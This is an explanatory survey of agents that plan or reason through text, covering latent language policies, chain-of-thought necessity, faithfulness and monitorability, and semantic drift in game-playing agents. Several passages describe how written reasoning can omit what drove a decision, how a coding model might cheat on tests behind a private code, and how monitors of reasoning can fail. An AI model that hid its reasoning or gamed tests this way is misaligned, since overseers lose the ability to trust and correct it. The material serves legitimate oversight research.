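# Natural-language bottlenecks: agents that must plan or reason through text

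## What it means to make an agent plan in text

A natural-language bottleneck is a design in which information must pass through human-readable text between an agent's internal state and its action. One such agent plays a strategy game and must choose a written command, such as "send idle peasant to mine", before any of its units move. Another is a language model that writes several pages of working before it edits a file. Designers build agents this way for two reasons. Language divides a long task into parts that people already find useful, which can make the task easier to learn. The text also lets people check a plan before the agent acts on it, provided that the text is related to the action.

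*Learning with Latent Language* (2017) described itself as the first work to treat a general learning problem as a search over strings of natural language. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended reading language models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave.

The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent receives an *observation*, the part of the world that reaches its inputs, such as the visible part of a game map or a user's prompt. It then takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation. Many agents also carry a *hidden state*, a set of numbers inside the network that stores earlier observations and unfinished computation. People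 can record these numbers but cannot directly interpret them. A bottleneck is meant to force some of that content into words.

### The instructor and the executor

The simplest agent of this kind has two parts. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, describe an *instructor* I, which takes an observation o and writes a message m, and an *executor* E, which turns the message into a low-level action a. The pair is a *latent language policy*. The message is "latent" because it is a variable inside the agent: the reward depends on what the agent does, and the words earn nothing by themselves. The agent draws a message first and an action second, so the probability of an action is a sum over all the messages that the instructor might have written:

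P(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) × E(a | m, o)

Jacob and colleagues use a toy game in which the instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the executor presses a button. Suppose the instructor sends "push red" 90% of the time when it sees a triangle, and the executor presses the button named in the message 80% of the time. When the instructor sees a triangle, the agent then presses red with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

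In this game the executor never receives the shape, so E(a | m, o) reduces to E(a | m). Any information the button press carries about the shape must have come through those two phrases, which makes the text a bottleneck by construction.

Letting the executor see the shape as well opens a *bypass*, a route by which information reaches the action without passing through the text. In the extreme case the executor ignores the message, so E(a | m, o) = E(a | o) for every m. That factor then comes out of the sum, the message probabilities add up to one, and P(a | o) = E(a | o). The agent behaves the same way whatever the instructor writes. Training does not prevent this if the direct route earns as much reward.

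Most working systems let some information bypass the text, often for good reason. In MiniRTS, the strategy game Jacob and colleagues used for their main experiments, the instructor and the executor both receive an encoding of the game state. The executor needs it because a command like "attack with dragon" doesn't specify where the dragon is. But the text can then account for only part of what the agent does.

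The same formula applies to language models. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) write it with a prompt X, a chain of thought Z and an output O. A *chain of thought* (CoT) is the text a language model writes before its answer or action and can reread as it continues. One network acts as both instructor and executor, and it has access to the prompt throughout.

### A bottleneck from limited computation

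A chain of thought can become a bottleneck because the model can do only so much sequential work between one token (a word or piece of a word) and the next. It is not a bottleneck by construction, since the model can still read the prompt.

Korbak and colleagues give the standard statement of the argument. Nearly all frontier language models are transformers, networks that produce each token in one pass up a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so information moves up the stack and across to later tokens, but never back down. A result at the top can reach the bottom again only if the model writes a token, which becomes input to the next pass. So a chain of steps longer than the stack must go through the text at some point.

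Suppose a model has 60 layers. Without writing anything down, it can perform at most 60 layers of computation in sequence. If it writes 1,000 tokens, the longest path is about 60,000 layers and passes through text 1,000 times. Making the model wider lets it do more computation in parallel but doesn't lengthen this path, so it helps little with problems in which each step depends on the result of the previous one.

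*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proved that transformers of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, a class that very shallow circuits can handle, if they write no intermediate steps. With T written steps, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve. In experiments, the written steps helped greatly on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially in models with few layers.

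How much a model needs to write down its reasoning depends on its architecture. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this precise with *opaque serial depth*, the longest run of sequential computation that a model can do without passing through readable text. A recurrent connection that carries activations from one token to the next lengthens that run, so the model has less need to write down its reasoning.

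Even for an ordinary transformer, the conclusion covers only tasks beyond the model's *no-CoT capability*, meaning what it can do without writing any reasoning before it answers. On easier tasks a model may still write out its reasoning, but Korbak and colleagues class this as a propensity, which later training could remove. *CoT necessity* means that the model could not have reached its answer without a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) count this condition as met when the model has a probability below 1% of giving that answer when it answers directly.

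Even when a model must reason in text to reach an answer, the text can omit factors that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses a patient and needs written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units. Once it has converted them, it can factor the patient's age into the diagnosis in a single pass, without mentioning age in its chain of thought.

### Dependence, bypass and ordinary meaning

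Three questions apply to every agent of this kind, and we can see how they differ in the executor's part of the formula, E(a | m, o).

*Dependence on the text* is the degree to which an agent's action changes when its message changes but the observation stays the same. Experimenters can test this directly by editing or deleting what the agent has written.

Keeping the message fixed while changing the observation or the hidden state tests whether information can bypass the text. If the action changes, there is a bypass. An agent can depend heavily on its text while a lot of information still bypasses it. For example, a robot with the written plan "pick up the cup" will do something else if the plan names a plate, but it will also move its arm differently if someone slides the cup to the left.

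*Do the words keep their ordinary meaning?* In the button game, the reward depends on the shape and the button, so two strategies earn the maximum. In one, "push red" leads to the red button; in the other, the instructor and the executor have both swapped the phrases, so "push red" leads to the blue button. The swapped agent has no bypass and its action depends entirely on the text, yet anyone who reads that text as ordinary English will predict the wrong button every time. The agent uses a *private code*, a mapping from text to action that works for the agent but differs from what the words mean to people. In *semantic drift*, agents come to use messages contrary to their ordinary meaning during training.

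Korbak and colleagues argue that words in a model's reasoning should keep their meaning because a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as human writers do. They call this a "natural language prior". Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this but add that training a model to solve hard problems rewards useful tokens whether or not they are readable. In March 2026 they judged that such training still shaped the chain of thought less than pre-training did, and that scaling it up might change this.

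*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a standard for readable bottlenecks. Pre-training must have taught the model to produce human-understandable output at the bottleneck. Its developers must not have added a new output space, such as continuous vectors or invented symbols, or modified the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations. Anyone who knows the architecture and the training recipe can apply this standard before training starts. The standard deliberately ignores ordinary reinforcement learning, even where that makes the text illegible, so a model can meet it and still use a private code.

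### Faithful, legible, monitorable

People who ask whether they can trust a chain of thought may have any of several properties in mind.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which the text states the factors and steps that produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They say human judges cannot grade faithfulness by reading, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. For example, if a loan-screening agent writes "Rejected: income too low for this sum" when the applicant's postcode determined the decision, the explanation is legible but unfaithful.

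*Legibility* is the degree to which a human can understand the text unaided. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score it from 0 to 4, separately from *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Legible text may be confused or have little bearing on the answer. Conversely, a warehouse agent's notes might read "K7>K3, shunt, 9 dead". If each item records a step the agent took and used, the notes are faithful, even though nobody on the warehouse floor can follow them.

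*Monitorability* is how accurately a monitor, human or automated, can predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, in this case from the agent's text. Bürger and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by Guan and colleagues, which also distinguishes between predicting an outcome, the process that led to it, and an influence on it. For example, a delivery robot might write "left corridor, it is shorter" whenever it turns left, even though glare from a window on the right is what makes it turn. A monitor relying on this text will always predict the turn correctly but get the reason wrong, because the text is unfaithful about why the robot turns.

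Real models show the same separation. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied a model that looks for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction linked to one of its stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that the step affected the verdict. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by marking every analysis "correct". In a second study, a monitor could tell whether an authoritative-sounding hint had changed a model's answer, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified.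 A rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the reasoning may not have helped the monitor at all.

A related term, *CoT controllability*, means how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. It matters because a model that can leave out a topic on request might also do so without being asked. However, controllability is only loosely linked to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that, across 12 models, the correlation between them varied with the kind of instruction and the kind of monitoring test.

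### How much the text carries

Information theory gives a way to say how much a chain of thought reveals about an output. The *conditional mutual information* is how much the text reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (The I here has nothing to do with the instructor.)

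Anwar and colleagues illustrate mutual information with a model that writes code and sometimes cheats by targeting the tests. Suppose that half its programs cheat and half its chains of thought describe cheating. If the two are unrelated, the text carries zero bits about whether the program cheats. If cheating text always comes before cheating code, and honest text before honest code, it carries one bit. It also carries one bit if the pairing is reversed, so that honest-sounding text always comes before cheating code and cheating text before honest code. Mutual information measures how well someone who knows the pairing can predict the output from the text, so it can be as high for a private code as for plain English.

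An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), proves that a chain of thought can improve a monitor's accuracy over the prompt alone only if this quantity is above zero, but that a positive value does not guarantee any improvement. For example, the text might predict which variable names the program will use but not whether it cheats. In some agents, a positive value also does not show that the action depends on the text. If a hidden state fixes the action and then also produces a matching sentence, the sentence predicts the action perfectly, but deleting it would not change the action.

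Whether text is narrow enough to restrict an agent depends on the format. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits. Jacob and colleagues limited their instructor to the 500 most frequent commands in their data, so each command carries at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Twenty tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits.

The executor in MiniRTS may have to choose among as many as 10²⁴ distinct actions in a single turn, and specifying one takes about 80 bits. A command carries only 9 bits, so most of the detail has to come from the game state, through the bypass. Twenty freely chosen tokens could carry up to 312 bits, nearly four times what is needed to specify the action. Sensible English carries far less than that, because most strings of tokens are gibberish, but even fluent prose can carry extra information. A free choice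 between two synonyms at nine places in a paragraph adds 9 bits, as much as a choice from the full list of 500 commands.

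## Learning a new task by writing a description of it

The instructor in the button game writes a new message for every action, but text can also hold what an agent has learned about a whole task. Suppose an agent discovers that treasure always lies one cell to the left of a star. It could store this as small changes to thousands of weights, or as the sentence "go to the cell to the left of the star", which it reads each time it acts. If it keeps only the sentence, the sentence has to contain everything it learned about the task.

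### Searching for a description that fits

*Learning with Latent Language*, by Andreas, Klein and Levine, describes a learner of this kind, meant to pick up a new task from a handful of examples. A large network can fit four or five examples in many ways, most of which fail on the next example. Fewer short English descriptions fit the same examples, and those that do tend to pick out distinctions that people find useful.

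Pretraining uses many tasks that come with descriptions. An *interpreter* f takes an input x and a description w, and training adjusts its weights η until it produces the right output y. For example, it learns to judge whether a picture matches the caption "a blue shape near a yellow triangle". A second network, the *proposal model*, learns to write candidate descriptions from a set of examples.

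A new task comes with examples but no description. The interpreter's weights now stay fixed. The proposal model writes a set number of candidates, the interpreter tries each one on the examples, and the learner keeps the candidate with the lowest total error:

w* = argmin over w of Σⱼ L(f(xⱼ; η, w), yⱼ)

Here L is the error on one example. For every later input x, the interpreter uses the same w* to compute f(x; η, w*). Strings are discrete, so the learner has no gradient to follow toward a better sentence and searches by sampling instead.

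Andreas and colleagues tried this on pictures and strings. In the picture task, four images share a concept and the model must decide whether a fifth fits. In the string task, the model sees five words before and after an edit and must apply the same edit to a sixth. One baseline, *Multitask*, learns a separate set of numbers for each task instead of a description. *Meta* summarises the examples as a vector and uses it to handle the new input. *Meta+Joint* does the same but also learns to predict descriptions during pretraining, then discards them.

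| Method | Pictures, % correct | Strings, % exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask | 59 | 50 |
| Meta | 64 | 62 |
| Meta+Joint | 64 | 59 |
| Search over descriptions | 70 | 76 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the pictures, and copying the word unchanged gives 18% on the strings. Accuracy on the pictures rose to 78% when the experimenters supplied the true description of the concept, so imperfect descriptions lowered the model's accuracy by about eight points.

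On the string task, the gain came from searching over candidate descriptions. The model scored 66% on the validation set with a single candidate, the same as Meta, and 80% with 100 candidates. It scored only 75% with descriptions written by people, some of whom, according to the paper, had written things like "I have no idea". But the search also selects whichever string works best with this interpreter, which need not be the one that best describes the rule to a person.

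### Searching for a policy

The third experiment was a treasure hunt on a two-dimensional map. In each task, the treasure lay at a fixed offset from a landmark, such as a heart, and the landmark moved from map to map. The agent had to walk to the treasure without entering water and then dig, which ended the episode. Nothing on the map indicated that landmarks and offsets mattered, but the human instructions the agent trained on made this obvious.

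Pretraining covered 250 tasks, each with an instruction and an expert policy for the agent to imitate. The interpreter was a policy that chose actions given the map and an instruction. The agent started each of 50 new tasks with no observations, so the proposal model just wrote 100 plausible instructions. The agent followed each instruction for 10 episodes and kept the one with the highest average reward. Nearly every sampled instruction sends the agent somewhere sensible, unlike random changes to a network's weights, most of which make it wander aimlessly.

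Reward stayed low while the agent was trying out instructions and jumped once it had picked one. Reward then immediately exceeded the Multitask baseline's but remained below the maximum of 3 points. Andreas and colleagues took the shortfall as a sign that the interpreter had somewhat overfitted to its pretraining maps. Reward rose further after they fine-tuned the policy's weights by ordinary reinforcement learning.

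Before fine-tuning, the agent keeps only the instruction string from its 1,000 episodes. It chose that string from 100 instructions that the proposal model had written without seeing the task, so the choice gives at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information about where the treasure is. The skills of walking and avoiding water are stored in the interpreter's weights, which have not yet been trained on the new task. After fine-tuning, the weights also store what the agent learned from the new task, and nothing in the training ensures that the instruction still describes what the agent does.

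### Can people read the strings?

In the treasure hunt, the instructions the agent chose closely matched human ones. For example, it chose "reach square left of triangle" where a person had written "reach cell on left of triangle". The picture descriptions rarely matched the true concept, even when the model classified correctly. When the concept was "a red ellipse is to the right of an ellipse", the model chose "a red shape is to the right of a red semicircle" and still classified the fifth picture correctly.

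In one of the string edits, the model's interpretation of a description departed from its words. The rule replaced the last two letters of words ending in "s" with "mu", so "washers" became "washemu". The model described this as "change last to m u if consonant" and correctly turned "prompters" into "promptemu". A person following that description would also change "sandier", which ends in a consonant, but the examples leave it alone. The interpreter combined the words with patterns learned in pretraining, which is a mild form of private code. Andreas and colleagues compared the model's descriptions with human ones but did not test whether people could use the model's.

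### Is the string doing the work?

Pretraining on descriptions changes a model's weights as well as giving it descriptions to search over. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) separated these effects in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*. They trained an image model so that a second network could write the correct description from its features. At test time they discarded the second network and classified images from the features alone, without using any text.

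On the shapes task, the model without a bottleneck scored 67.3%, against 66.6% for the search over descriptions and 60.6% for a baseline without language. The difference between the two language methods is within the margin of error. On photographs of birds, the model without a bottleneck scored 61.2% and the baseline 58.0%, while the search over descriptions fell to 54.0%. Its captions often contained mistakes, such as the wrong colour for a beak, and the classifier relied entirely on them.

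Meta+Joint was meant to settle the same question in the original experiments, but it gave no benefit. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that only the network that processed the examples learned from language, while the network that processed the new picture overfitted. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the text bottleneck itself improved picture classification. It doesn't apply to the treasure hunt, where the strings also gave the agent sensible behaviours to try.

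### Rules that describe part of a strategy

Many skills can't be fully described in a sentence. A driver can write down that triangular signs mean stop, but not how hard to press the brake at each moment. *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava, Colas and colleagues, 2024) presents a training loop for agents whose strategies people can only partly describe.

The agent first collects episodes with its current policy. A language model then receives the episodes with the highest and lowest rewards and writes a rule for obtaining high reward. The agent learns a new policy under that rule, and the cycle repeats. The low-reward episodes matter because successful episodes share many irrelevant features. For example, if every episode starts with a step north, the model can tell that this step didn't earn the reward only by comparing successes with failures.

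For reinforcement-learning agents, the rule acts through Q-learning. The agent keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the total reward it will get after taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that maximises Q(s′, a′) + λ log π_L(a′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. The probability π_L(a′) comes from a language model that has the rule in its prompt, and λ sets how much the rule counts. With λ = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning.

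Suppose an agent can go right or up, and the rule leads the language model to give "right" a probability of 0.9 and "up" 0.1. With λ = 0.25, the rule gives "right" an advantage of 0.25 × ln 9, or about 0.55. The update therefore uses "right" unless experience has put "up" ahead by more than that in the table. Where the rule gives no guidance, the language model should spread its probability evenly, so that the table alone determines the choice.

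The weights, or here the table of Q-values, therefore carry part of what the agent has learned, as the authors intend. Each new policy takes the action with the highest Q-value. The rule affects that choice only through its earlier influence on the table, so deleting the rule after the last update would not change the agent's behaviour.

When the policy is itself a language model, Srivastava and colleagues add the rule to its prompt. The model's weights don't change, so only the rule carries over from one round to the next.

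### Five tasks

In the simplest task, which addresses the problem of private codes, a speaker sees five balls, two of them blue, and sends numbers to help a listener pick the blue ones. Any one-to-one code between numbers and balls earns full reward, but people prefer that "1" mean ball 1. Ordinary Q-learning agents solved the game with arbitrary codes. Agents that wrote their own rules learned just as fast and converged on the code people prefer. Under an early rule, the listener chose ball 4 whenever it heard 2, 3, 4 or 5. By the fifth round, the rule was to choose the ball whose number the speaker sent.

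A language model might favour that code regardless of what the episodes contain. A control experiment tested this by fixing the speaker to a scrambled code. The rules then described the scrambled code, and the listener adapted faster than one permanently instructed to pick the number it heard.

In the second task, agents crossed a 7×7 maze in which some squares were coloured. Red meant that the best move was south, and blue meant north and then east. The rule gave no advantage on the first maze. On a second maze with the same colour scheme, the agent with a rule learned faster than plain Q-learning. This comparison somewhat favours the agent with a rule, since the plain Q-learning agent couldn't see colours. A fairer baseline, which had colour as an input, improved faster at first but took longer to converge, and it struggled when the colours changed meaning.

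The maze also shows how incomplete the rules were. All the final rules included the meaning of red (go south), and 60% included the meaning of blue. Yet when a language model chose every move from those rules, without any Q-learning, it solved none of the mazes in the time allowed. Some rules covered uncoloured squares, for example by telling the agent to keep going east until it saw red. The paper concludes that the agent also needed experience that the rules couldn't express.

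In the third and fourth tasks, a speaker described an image so that a listener could reconstruct it. The images were arrangements of coloured shapes in one task and photographs of birds in the other. The speaker was a language model with the rule in its prompt. Rules improved the reconstructions even when the listener restarted from its original weights in each round, so the improvement had to come from the descriptions. The improvement was larger when the listener kept its training between rounds.

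In the fifth task, a robot arm learned where to grip a heavy paper bag. A vision-language model with no experience of the task recommended the handles, which could tear. After comparing good and bad grips, the model produced rules such as "Grasp the bottom of the object". The robot learned faster with these rules than with no rule or with the advice to use the handles.

### Does the content of the rule matter?

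To test whether a rule helps just because it adds text, Srivastava and colleagues swapped the labels on good and bad episodes before the language model wrote its rule. In another variant, they showed the model only the good episodes. The comparison is fullest for the bird task, where a reconstruction scores higher when it is closer to the target than to similar photographs that differ in the chosen property.

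| Property | Contrasting episodes | Good episodes only | Swapped labels | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2.93 | 2.64 | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| Background | 2.30 | 1.78 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Species | 2.69 | 2.51 | 1.21 | 1.59 |

Each figure averages five trials and has an uncertainty of 0.3 to 0.5. The contrasting rules clearly beat having no rule, and swapping the labels removed the benefit, so the content of the rule matters. The evidence that contrasting rules beat rules from good episodes alone is weaker, because their ranges overlap. In the ball game, reward after 6,000 episodes was 0.96 with contrasting rules, 0.91 with rules from good episodes and 0.80 with swapped labels.

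These tests don't show that the bottleneck has to be language, because they didn't compare language with a learned numerical code. The paper says such a code would need training on many variations of a task before it meant anything.

Srivastava and colleagues also gave the rules and descriptions to people. Fifty students solved a maze either unaided, with a map of the best moves in a similar maze, or with a rule that an agent had learned there. Those with the rule needed the fewest steps. Twenty crowdworkers rebuilt shape images faster and more accurately from rule-guided descriptions. Another 12 described birds, and the descriptions written with a rule led to better reconstructions, significantly so for colour and species. People can use this text to do the tasks, but no study asked them to predict an agent's next action from its rule, which someone overseeing the agent would need to do.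 The researchers warn that a readable but wrong rule could create false trust.

### Language-model agents that write their own lessons

Many agents run on language models whose weights their users can't change, so text is the natural place to store what they learn. *LangMARL* (2026) treats an agent's written instructions as the parameters of its policy. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model find the first decision where a successful and a failed attempt diverged, then state the general rule behind the difference.

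Writing a good rule from experience remains difficult, at least for small models. In *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on text-based games. Rules of 15 to 38 words written by people raised the success rate from 15.6% to 20.6%. Rules that the models derived from their own episodes gave no reliable gain over the original instructions, even when the models could compare two actions taken from the same state. Of the 32 model-derived rules they examined, Ray and Goyal judged only seven to be usable strategies grounded in the episodes. In the coloured maze, by contrast, a rule had to capture only two regularities.

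An agent can also store a written lesson without using its content. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, altered the stored experience of four kinds of agent, which included full records of past attempts and short written lessons. Damaging the lessons often made little difference, whereas damaging the records usually hurt performance, except on question-answering tasks where the model's existing knowledge was enough.

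One of these agents, ReasoningBank, stored only lessons. Its success on web tasks fell when Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons, but hardly changed when they replaced them with irrelevant advice or strings of symbols. The agent benefited from having some text in that position, but the text's meaning mattered little. Swapped labels did harm in the bird task, but they produce a coherent rule for doing badly, which an agent may follow even if it can ignore gibberish.

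## Written commands inside a game-playing agent

In the treasure hunt, one sentence was enough for the whole task, but a player commanding an army has to change the plan every minute or so as enemy units appear and money runs out. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that writes a new English command each time its plan changes.

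The agent plays MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game based on an engine from *ELF* (2017), a research platform for such games. Each side starts with a town hall and three peasants on a random map. Peasants mine resources and construct buildings, the buildings produce soldiers, and the soldiers try to destroy the enemy's base. Spearmen beat cavalry, cavalry beat swordmen, and swordmen beat spearmen, while archers work best against dragons. The best units to build therefore depend on what the enemy is building, which the player can see only by sending units to scout.

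### Two people, one army

Hu and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing together against a scripted opponent. Both people saw the same map. The instructor could type any command, pause the game to think, and warn a partner who failed to follow orders, but could not move units. The executor moved the units with a mouse, could ask for clarification, and was supposed to carry out the commands even if another move looked more likely to win. New players practised with a bot, and a script checked, for example, that they built a barrack when told to.

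The recordings cover 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, each paired with the actions that followed. The teams won 58.6% of their games. A typical game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, and each instruction took about seven low-level actions. Most instructions were simple, but some required counting or waiting for a condition, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

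### How the networks divide the work

A separate yes/no classifier first decides whether to issue a new command or keep the current one. For a new command, the instructor network chooses from the 500 most frequent commands in the recordings. It encodes the game state and each command as vectors and scores each command by the dot product of its vector with the game state's. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

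For each unit, the executor network picks an action type, such as move, attack or gather, and then a target. It takes the game state and the last five commands as input, and weights the commands separately for each unit. A scout can therefore keep following an old command to explore while a new peasant follows the latest command to mine.

Hu and colleagues trained both networks by imitation, the instructor on what the human instructors typed and the executor on what the human executors did next. Neither network received a reward for winning. People sometimes took a while to react to a command, so the researchers removed the idle frames between each command and the first action after it. This kept the executor from learning the same delay.

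### What the commands added

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained an executor that received no commands and imitated the human actions directly. They then had it play against agents that encoded commands in different ways.

| How the executor encodes a command | Error in predicting human actions | Win / lose / draw, % |
|---|---|---|
| No commands | 3.15 | 41.2 / 40.7 / 18.1 |
| One separate vector per command | 3.05 | 49.6 / 37.9 / 12.5 |
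| Sum of word vectors | 2.89 | 54.2 / 33.9 / 11.9 |
| Recurrent network, sensitive to word order | 2.88 | 57.9 / 30.5 / 11.7 |

In the top row, the agent without commands plays itself, so wins and losses are nearly even. The best agent with commands won almost twice as often as it lost.

The error, a negative log-likelihood, fell by 0.27 when the executor had access to the commands. This drop is a rough estimate of the mutual information between commands and actions in human play, conditional on the game state.

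The improvement most likely comes from the commands telling the executor what a group of actions is for, since the instructor sees almost nothing that the executor does not, only a running average of the enemy units seen so far. A peasant walking east might be about to mine, build or scout. An agent that imitates the walk directly has to guess which, and may guess differently a moment later, whereas a command fixes the purpose for a while.

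Treating a command as a string of words also helped. When the instructor stored each command as an unrelated symbol, increasing the number of commands from 250 to 500 lowered its win rate from 49.7% to 43.1%. With a recurrent network, which can reuse what it learns about "archer" in every command that mentions archers, the same increase raised the win rate from 55.4% to 57.9%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the compositional structure of language. In a review published by NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer asked for a direct test of whether the generated commands were compositional and suggested an analogy task.

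Hu and colleagues also watched the agent play. Most commands made sense, and the executor mostly carried them out, even building the correct number when told to build three dragons. But it sometimes acted without instruction, as some human executors had. The researchers also took this as a sign that the network had not fully learned how actions depend on commands. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with units it did not have, and the executor then played weakly.

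Imitation trains both networks to use words as people do. It also makes the agent's skill depend on the standard of play in the recordings. Hu and colleagues suggested reinforcement learning as the next step, but a reward for winning does nothing to preserve the words' ordinary meanings.

### How a reward can reverse the meaning of a command

Jacob and colleagues worked out when this goes wrong in their button game. Only the instructor sees the shape, and the pair earns 1 for pressing red for a triangle or blue for a square, and 0 otherwise.

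Each agent has one adjustable number. The instructor's, θ_I, is the probability that it sends the correct phrase in ordinary English, which is "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The executor's, θ_E, is the probability that it presses the button the phrase names. When θ_E is above ½, the executor usually follows the phrase's ordinary meaning. Semantic drift occurs if θ_E starts above ½ and ends below it.

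The pair presses the correct button if both agents get it right or both get it wrong, so the expected reward is

J = θ_I θ_E + (1 − θ_I)(1 − θ_E)

and its gradients are

∂J/∂θ_I = 2θ_E − 1  and  ∂J/∂θ_E = 2θ_I − 1

(Jacob and colleagues give gradients half this size, because their reward formula has an extra factor of ½. This affects how fast the agents learn but not what they learn.)

Each agent's gradient depends only on the other agent. If the executor usually obeys, the instructor gets more reward by using the phrases correctly. But if the instructor is usually wrong, the executor gets more reward by doing the opposite of what it is told. When an obedient executor is paired with an instructor that is usually wrong, the starting values determine whether the instructor learns to use the phrases correctly or the executor learns to do the opposite.

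Jacob and colleagues let the learning steps shrink towards zero, so that both parameters move smoothly over time. Adding the two gradients shows that θ_I + θ_E − 1 changes at a rate proportional to its own value, so it moves further from zero in whichever direction it started. Meanwhile, the difference between θ_I and θ_E shrinks, so both parameters end at 1 or both end at 0. In their first proposition, they show that if θ_I + θ_E starts below 1, the executor ends at θ_E = 0 and presses the wrong button for every phrase.

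Suppose the instructor starts at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. The sum is 0.9, so the pair will drift, even though the executor initially leans toward ordinary English.

| Training time (arbitrary units) | Instructor θ_I | Executor θ_E | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

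At first the instructor improves slightly, because the executor obeys more often than not. But the executor moves away from ordinary English twice as fast as the instructor moves towards it. Once the executor obeys less than half the time, the instructor starts moving away from ordinary English too. By the end, the instructor responds to a triangle by sending "push blue", and the executor presses red when told "push blue" and blue when told "push red".

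The reward rises throughout, from 0.46 to 1. Someone who tracked only the reward would see training go perfectly.

Pretraining the executor makes drift less likely but does not rule it out. If the instructor starts at a random value between 0 and 1, an executor that starts at 0.6 will drift 40% of the time, and one that starts at 0.9 will drift 10% of the time. If the instructor starts at 0.5, choosing between phrases with equal probability, no executor that starts above 0.5 will drift.

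### Two instructors share an executor

In human languages, words tend to last longer when more people use them and use them more often. Inspired by this, Jacob and colleagues paired one executor with several instructors that had different goals.

A second task in the button game reverses the rewards, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, but the two instructors share one executor. θ_I1 is the probability that the first instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and θ_I2 is the same probability for the second instructor. If the executor follows ordinary English, θ_I1 should move towards 1 and θ_I2 towards 0.

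The gradient for the shared executor is proportional to θ_I1 − θ_I2. If both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6, as before, the executor's gradient is now zero. Both instructors usually send "push blue" for a triangle, which is a mistake in the first task and correct in the second. If the executor reversed the meanings, it would gain as much in the first task as it lost in the second, so the two tasks' gradients cancel.

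The instructors do change during training. Because the executor usually obeys, the first learns to send "push red" for a triangle more often and the second less often. This makes θ_I1 − θ_I2 positive, which pushes the executor further towards ordinary English, and the instructors then separate faster. Training ends with θ_I1 = 1, θ_I2 = 0 and θ_E = 1.

The second proposition generalises this. If the executor starts above ½ and the two instructors start at the same value, whatever it is, the executor never drifts.

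This is close to the simplest case in which drift can arise. There are two shapes, two phrases and two buttons, and each agent has one parameter, which forces it to treat the two phrases as opposites. The tasks are also exact opposites and count equally. The shared starting point matters too. If the first instructor starts at 0.2 and the second at 0.8, an executor that starts at 0.6 ends up with the meanings reversed after all. Jacob and colleagues leave the theory of richer games and more complex agents to future work, but they did test the idea in MiniRTS.

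### Training the whole agent to win

In these experiments, the instructor and executor started from the imitation-trained networks and then learned together by reinforcement learning. They received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

Jacob and colleagues created different tasks by changing how much damage each type of unit does to other units. Under the original rules, archers do double damage to dragons. Under one set of altered rules, dragons do double damage to dragons and archers have no special advantage. The change affects when "build archer" is a good command but should not affect what the command means.

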